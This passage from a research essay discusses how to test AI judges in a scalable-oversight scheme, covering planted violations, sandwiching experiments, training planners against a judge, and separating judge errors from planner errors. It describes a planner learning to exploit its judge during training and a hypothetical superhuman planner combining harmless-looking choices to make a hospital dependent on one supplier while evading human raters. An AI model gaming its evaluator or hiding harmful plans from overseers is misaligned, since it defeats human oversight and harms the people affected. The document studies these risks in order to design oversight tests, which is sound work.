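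The main difficulty is making sure that the trade-off is the same across subtasks. A restaurant and another guest might do different things with the information, and people might reasonably want a larger benefit in one case. Testers therefore have to measure people's exchange rates in the same subtasks and count only the part of the change in the judge's rate that doesn't also appear in people's rates.

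Testers could adapt a design from Trhlik and colleagues, who studied how models' preferences change with the task. Choices between outcomes don't determine a zero point, so the researchers set the value of "no change" to zero in every setting. A test of the judge could include a partial solution that does nothing for each kind of subtask, to check whether the judge uses the same zero point across them.

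### Added context

In this test, the judge sees a partial solution first alone, then with the parts around it, and finally with a summary of the plan. Testers record each time the judge reverses its verdict and ask people to judge the same versions. For example, evidence that a restaurant guest gave consent should often reverse a rejection, but the colour of the restaurant's walls should not.

Some verdicts change no matter what testers add. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, trivial additions, such as mentioning that a conversation took place over breakfast, reversed 6.9% of verdicts. So if relevant context reversed 9% of a judge's verdicts, most of those reversals might be noise. Testers therefore need to rerun the cases both unchanged and with trivial additions.

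Counting reversals can also miss smaller changes. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) instead adds details about consequences, emotions or relationships to a case and measures how much they change the probability that a model will choose to break a rule. Most shifts were 5 to 15 percentage points towards breaking it. Whether such a shift is an error depends on the case, since avoiding serious harm may be a good reason to break a rule.

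### Parts and wholes

Testers would use plans with three or four parts, which people can judge as a whole. They would collect verdicts on the parts from both the judge and people, and verdicts on the whole from people. If people and the judge accept every part but people reject the whole, the task lacks part-whole agreement. The judge's verdicts are wrong only where they differ from people's verdicts on the same parts.

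Sometimes an answer is faulty because a part is missing. For example, if planning a dinner doesn't include a subtask for checking guests' allergies, every part of the plan can pass and a guest can still fall ill. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a study of tasks that require complete answers, in which AI judges that assessed the whole answer against detailed criteria outperformed judges that checked small pieces.

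The verdict on the whole may also be the wrong one, because an evaluator can miss more in a longer text. The overload that Akinwande and colleagues found in AI judges could affect people too, so the tasks have to be short and the people need plenty of time.

### Planted violations

Testers can also take an acceptable partial solution, add one violation to a copy, and have the judge assess the two versions in separate runs. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design with medical conversations. A model wrote two answers, one meant to meet a criterion and one meant to violate it. The verdicts of the judge, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, differed in the expected way in only 37.7% of 493 pairs.

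This is a very poor result, but the judge was small and old, and some of the answers may not have met or violated the criterion as intended. People should confirm every planted violation before it counts. Planted violations are probably easier to notice than those a planner produces itself, so failing this test is stronger evidence against the assumption than passing it is in favor.

Testers should also record why the judge rejected a part. Mohammadi's step-checking judge detected 257 of 300 planted faults but named the wrong type for 74 of them. If a judge rejects a message because it is curt, when the real violation is that it discloses an illness, the planner could make the message more polite and keep the disclosure. Including a polite copy with the same disclosure in the test would expose the judge's error.

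### Training against the judge, and updating it

To test the effect of training, developers would train a planner on the judge's scores while a panel of people labels partial solutions from several points in the training run. The panel's labels must never affect the reward, and its members shouldn't know which point each partial solution comes from.

*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a partial version of this test. Its researchers sampled 100 answers from between steps 20 and 200 of a training run and marked 664 items themselves. The judge used in training agreed with them on 89.3% of the items, with a kappa of 0.76. This is encouraging about the judge's average accuracy, but one figure for the whole run can't show whether the judge was getting worse by the end.

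AI models would be a poor substitute for the human panel. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clarifying the marking criteria made AI judges agree more with one another but not with people.

If false approvals rise, the planner may have learned to exploit the judge, or its subtasks may have become harder. To find out which, developers can train a second planner on the verifier's reward alone and compare the two. The rise refutes the assumption in either case, but the comparison shows whether a different reward would help.

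To test whether the judge follows a change in human values, developers would have it score a fixed set of partial solutions, retrain it on feedback from people who have become more protective of medical information, and have it score the set again. The feedback should concern only ordinary human-level tasks, as in Mai and colleagues' algorithm. If the assumption holds, the judge should become stricter wherever medical information is at stake, including in bookings that the feedback never mentioned. Because any retraining may change some scores, developers should also retrain a second copy of the judge, for comparison, on the same amount of feedback from people whose values have not changed.

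Bagaria and colleagues tried a quicker version, reversing the criterion in the judge's instructions and keeping the answer the same. The judge reversed its verdict for only 16.8% of one model's answers and 32.2% of another's. Some of the unchanged verdicts may have been right, because an answer that never mentions a drug, for example, fails both "recommends the drug" and "advises against the drug". Still, a judge that mostly ignores a reversed instruction is unlikely to follow changes in people's values.

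### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra proposed an experimental design called sandwiching in 2021, and *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) reports a first, simplified version. The design uses a task at which a model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work from the model without help from the experts, who only assess the result at the end. This puts the non-experts in the position everyone would be in with a superhuman AI, except that the experts can find the non-experts' mistakes.

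In the first experiment, people could chat with a language model while answering multiple-choice questions. Some came from specialised exams (MMLU), and others were about stories of roughly 5,000 words (QuALITY), which participants had only five minutes to consult.

| Correct answers | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
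| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts, from published estimates | 90% | 94% |

People and the model together did better than either alone, but the experiment was small. Each set had 100 questions per condition and results from four people. The researchers excluded a fifth person from each group for doing too well without help. They also used existing answer keys in place of experts and showed participants the correct answer after each question, but nobody could provide those answers for a superhuman AI.

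Participants were sometimes confidently wrong. Bowman and colleagues combined the four people's answers, weighting each by confidence. The combined answers with the highest possible confidence were wrong 19% of the time on the exam questions and 12% on the stories.

Later experiments tested other kinds of help. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, studies from 2023 and 2024 found that judges were more accurate when two models argued for opposing answers than when a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested nine forms of AI assistance for people checking facts. People were more accurate than the model only when the model's confidence was low. In a study by Recchia and colleagues, freelancers did no better than the AI they were supposed to check.

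Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) came closer to what Mai and colleagues have in mind in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*. Their system helps a non-expert specify a website by dividing the job into a tree of small decisions. The user chooses or ranks options for each decision, and the system then writes the complete specification. Feedback on the parts improved the whole specification, which met 55% of the user's real requirements with Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 36% after an ordinary conversation. But AI models played most of the users and scored most of the results. The users were also stating their own preferences, so the study didn't test whether a judge applies other people's values consistently.

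Mai and colleagues suggest using sandwiching on risky tasks that AI agents perform in expert domains, with a non-expert giving feedback on the partial solutions. This would test the whole framework, so bad results could come from either the non-expert's verdicts or the planner's assembly. To test the assumption about the judge, researchers would have to replace the non-expert with the AI judge and ask the experts to assess every part as well as the complete solution.

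Sandwiching works best on questions that experts answer more accurately than non-experts. On a question of values, such as how much privacy a guest should give up for a better table, the two groups can disagree without either being wrong, so the gap between their answers doesn't measure error.

Experiments will probably have to provide most of the evidence for now. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using this kind of oversight protocol in production.

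### Telling the judge's errors from the planner's

When a complete solution turns out badly, testers can have the panel rescore its parts and then change one thing at a time.

- If the panel rejects a part that the judge approved, the judge made an error. Replacing the part with an acceptable one shows whether that error spoiled the result.
- If the panel accepts every part and the same parts work well in a different order, the planner assembled them badly. The eighteen restaurant bookings are an example.
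- If the panel accepts every part and no way of assembling them works, the parts are incompatible, like the two drugs that are dangerous together, and the fault is in how the planner divided the task.

A solution can have several of these faults, so testers should keep looking after they find the first. Bowkis and colleagues make a similar distinction for AI safety research, between getting individual results wrong and combining correct results into a wrong conclusion.

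Asking AI models where a solution went wrong is much less reliable than changing its parts. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), four AI judges all named the same faulty step in only 3 of 57 agent runs. Their disagreements were often small, since at least two judges were within one step of each other in 56 runs. But an error of one step could be enough to blame a partial solution for a fault in the later assembly.

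### What would not refute the assumption

A single false approval wouldn't refute the assumption, because both versions allow some errors. Reversed verdicts on close cases that also divide people wouldn't refute it either, unless the reversals consistently favoured one kind of plan. If the judge disagrees with people's first reactions but informed people agree with the judge, the result counts in the judge's favour.

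A failure by one judge refutes the assumption only for that judge. The small model that Bagaria and colleagues tested isn't human-level, and nobody had trained it on feedback about the relevant values. A general refutation would need several strong judges, all trained for the purpose, to fail on the same kinds of subtask. The refutation would be more convincing if the more capable judges did no better than the others.

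### Success on checkable tasks may not carry over

All these tests need trustworthy verdicts, so researchers will tend to choose tasks where they can get them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that only experts can check, as well as finished research projects whose results came out after the model's training cutoff. They also point out that researchers can't measure how well success carries over to a harder task unless they can evaluate performance on that task.

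A superhuman planner's subtasks might be very different from those in any test, since a test set written in advance can't include subtasks that nobody has thought of. Bowkis and colleagues expect advanced AI systems to use concepts that people don't have and to make mistakes that people wouldn't.

The framework partly answers this, because people should be able to check any subtask that is simple enough for a human-level judge. A human panel could audit real subtasks throughout training. If its members began to disagree or give up, developers would learn that the subtasks were no longer simple enough.

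The audit would miss subtasks that only look simple. Suppose the judge has to choose the cheaper of two suppliers for a hospital. This seems easy and harmless, and every rater agrees with the judge. But the planner may have predicted that this choice, combined with several others, will leave the hospital dependent on one company for an essential drug. The raters' agreement would then be no evidence that the choice was acceptable.

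Researchers could measure how often this happens on tasks that experts understand. Raters would judge each part of a plan, hear from an expert how it fits into the whole, and then judge it again. If they change more verdicts when the planner is more capable, good results with weaker planners are little reason to trust the judge with a superhuman planner.
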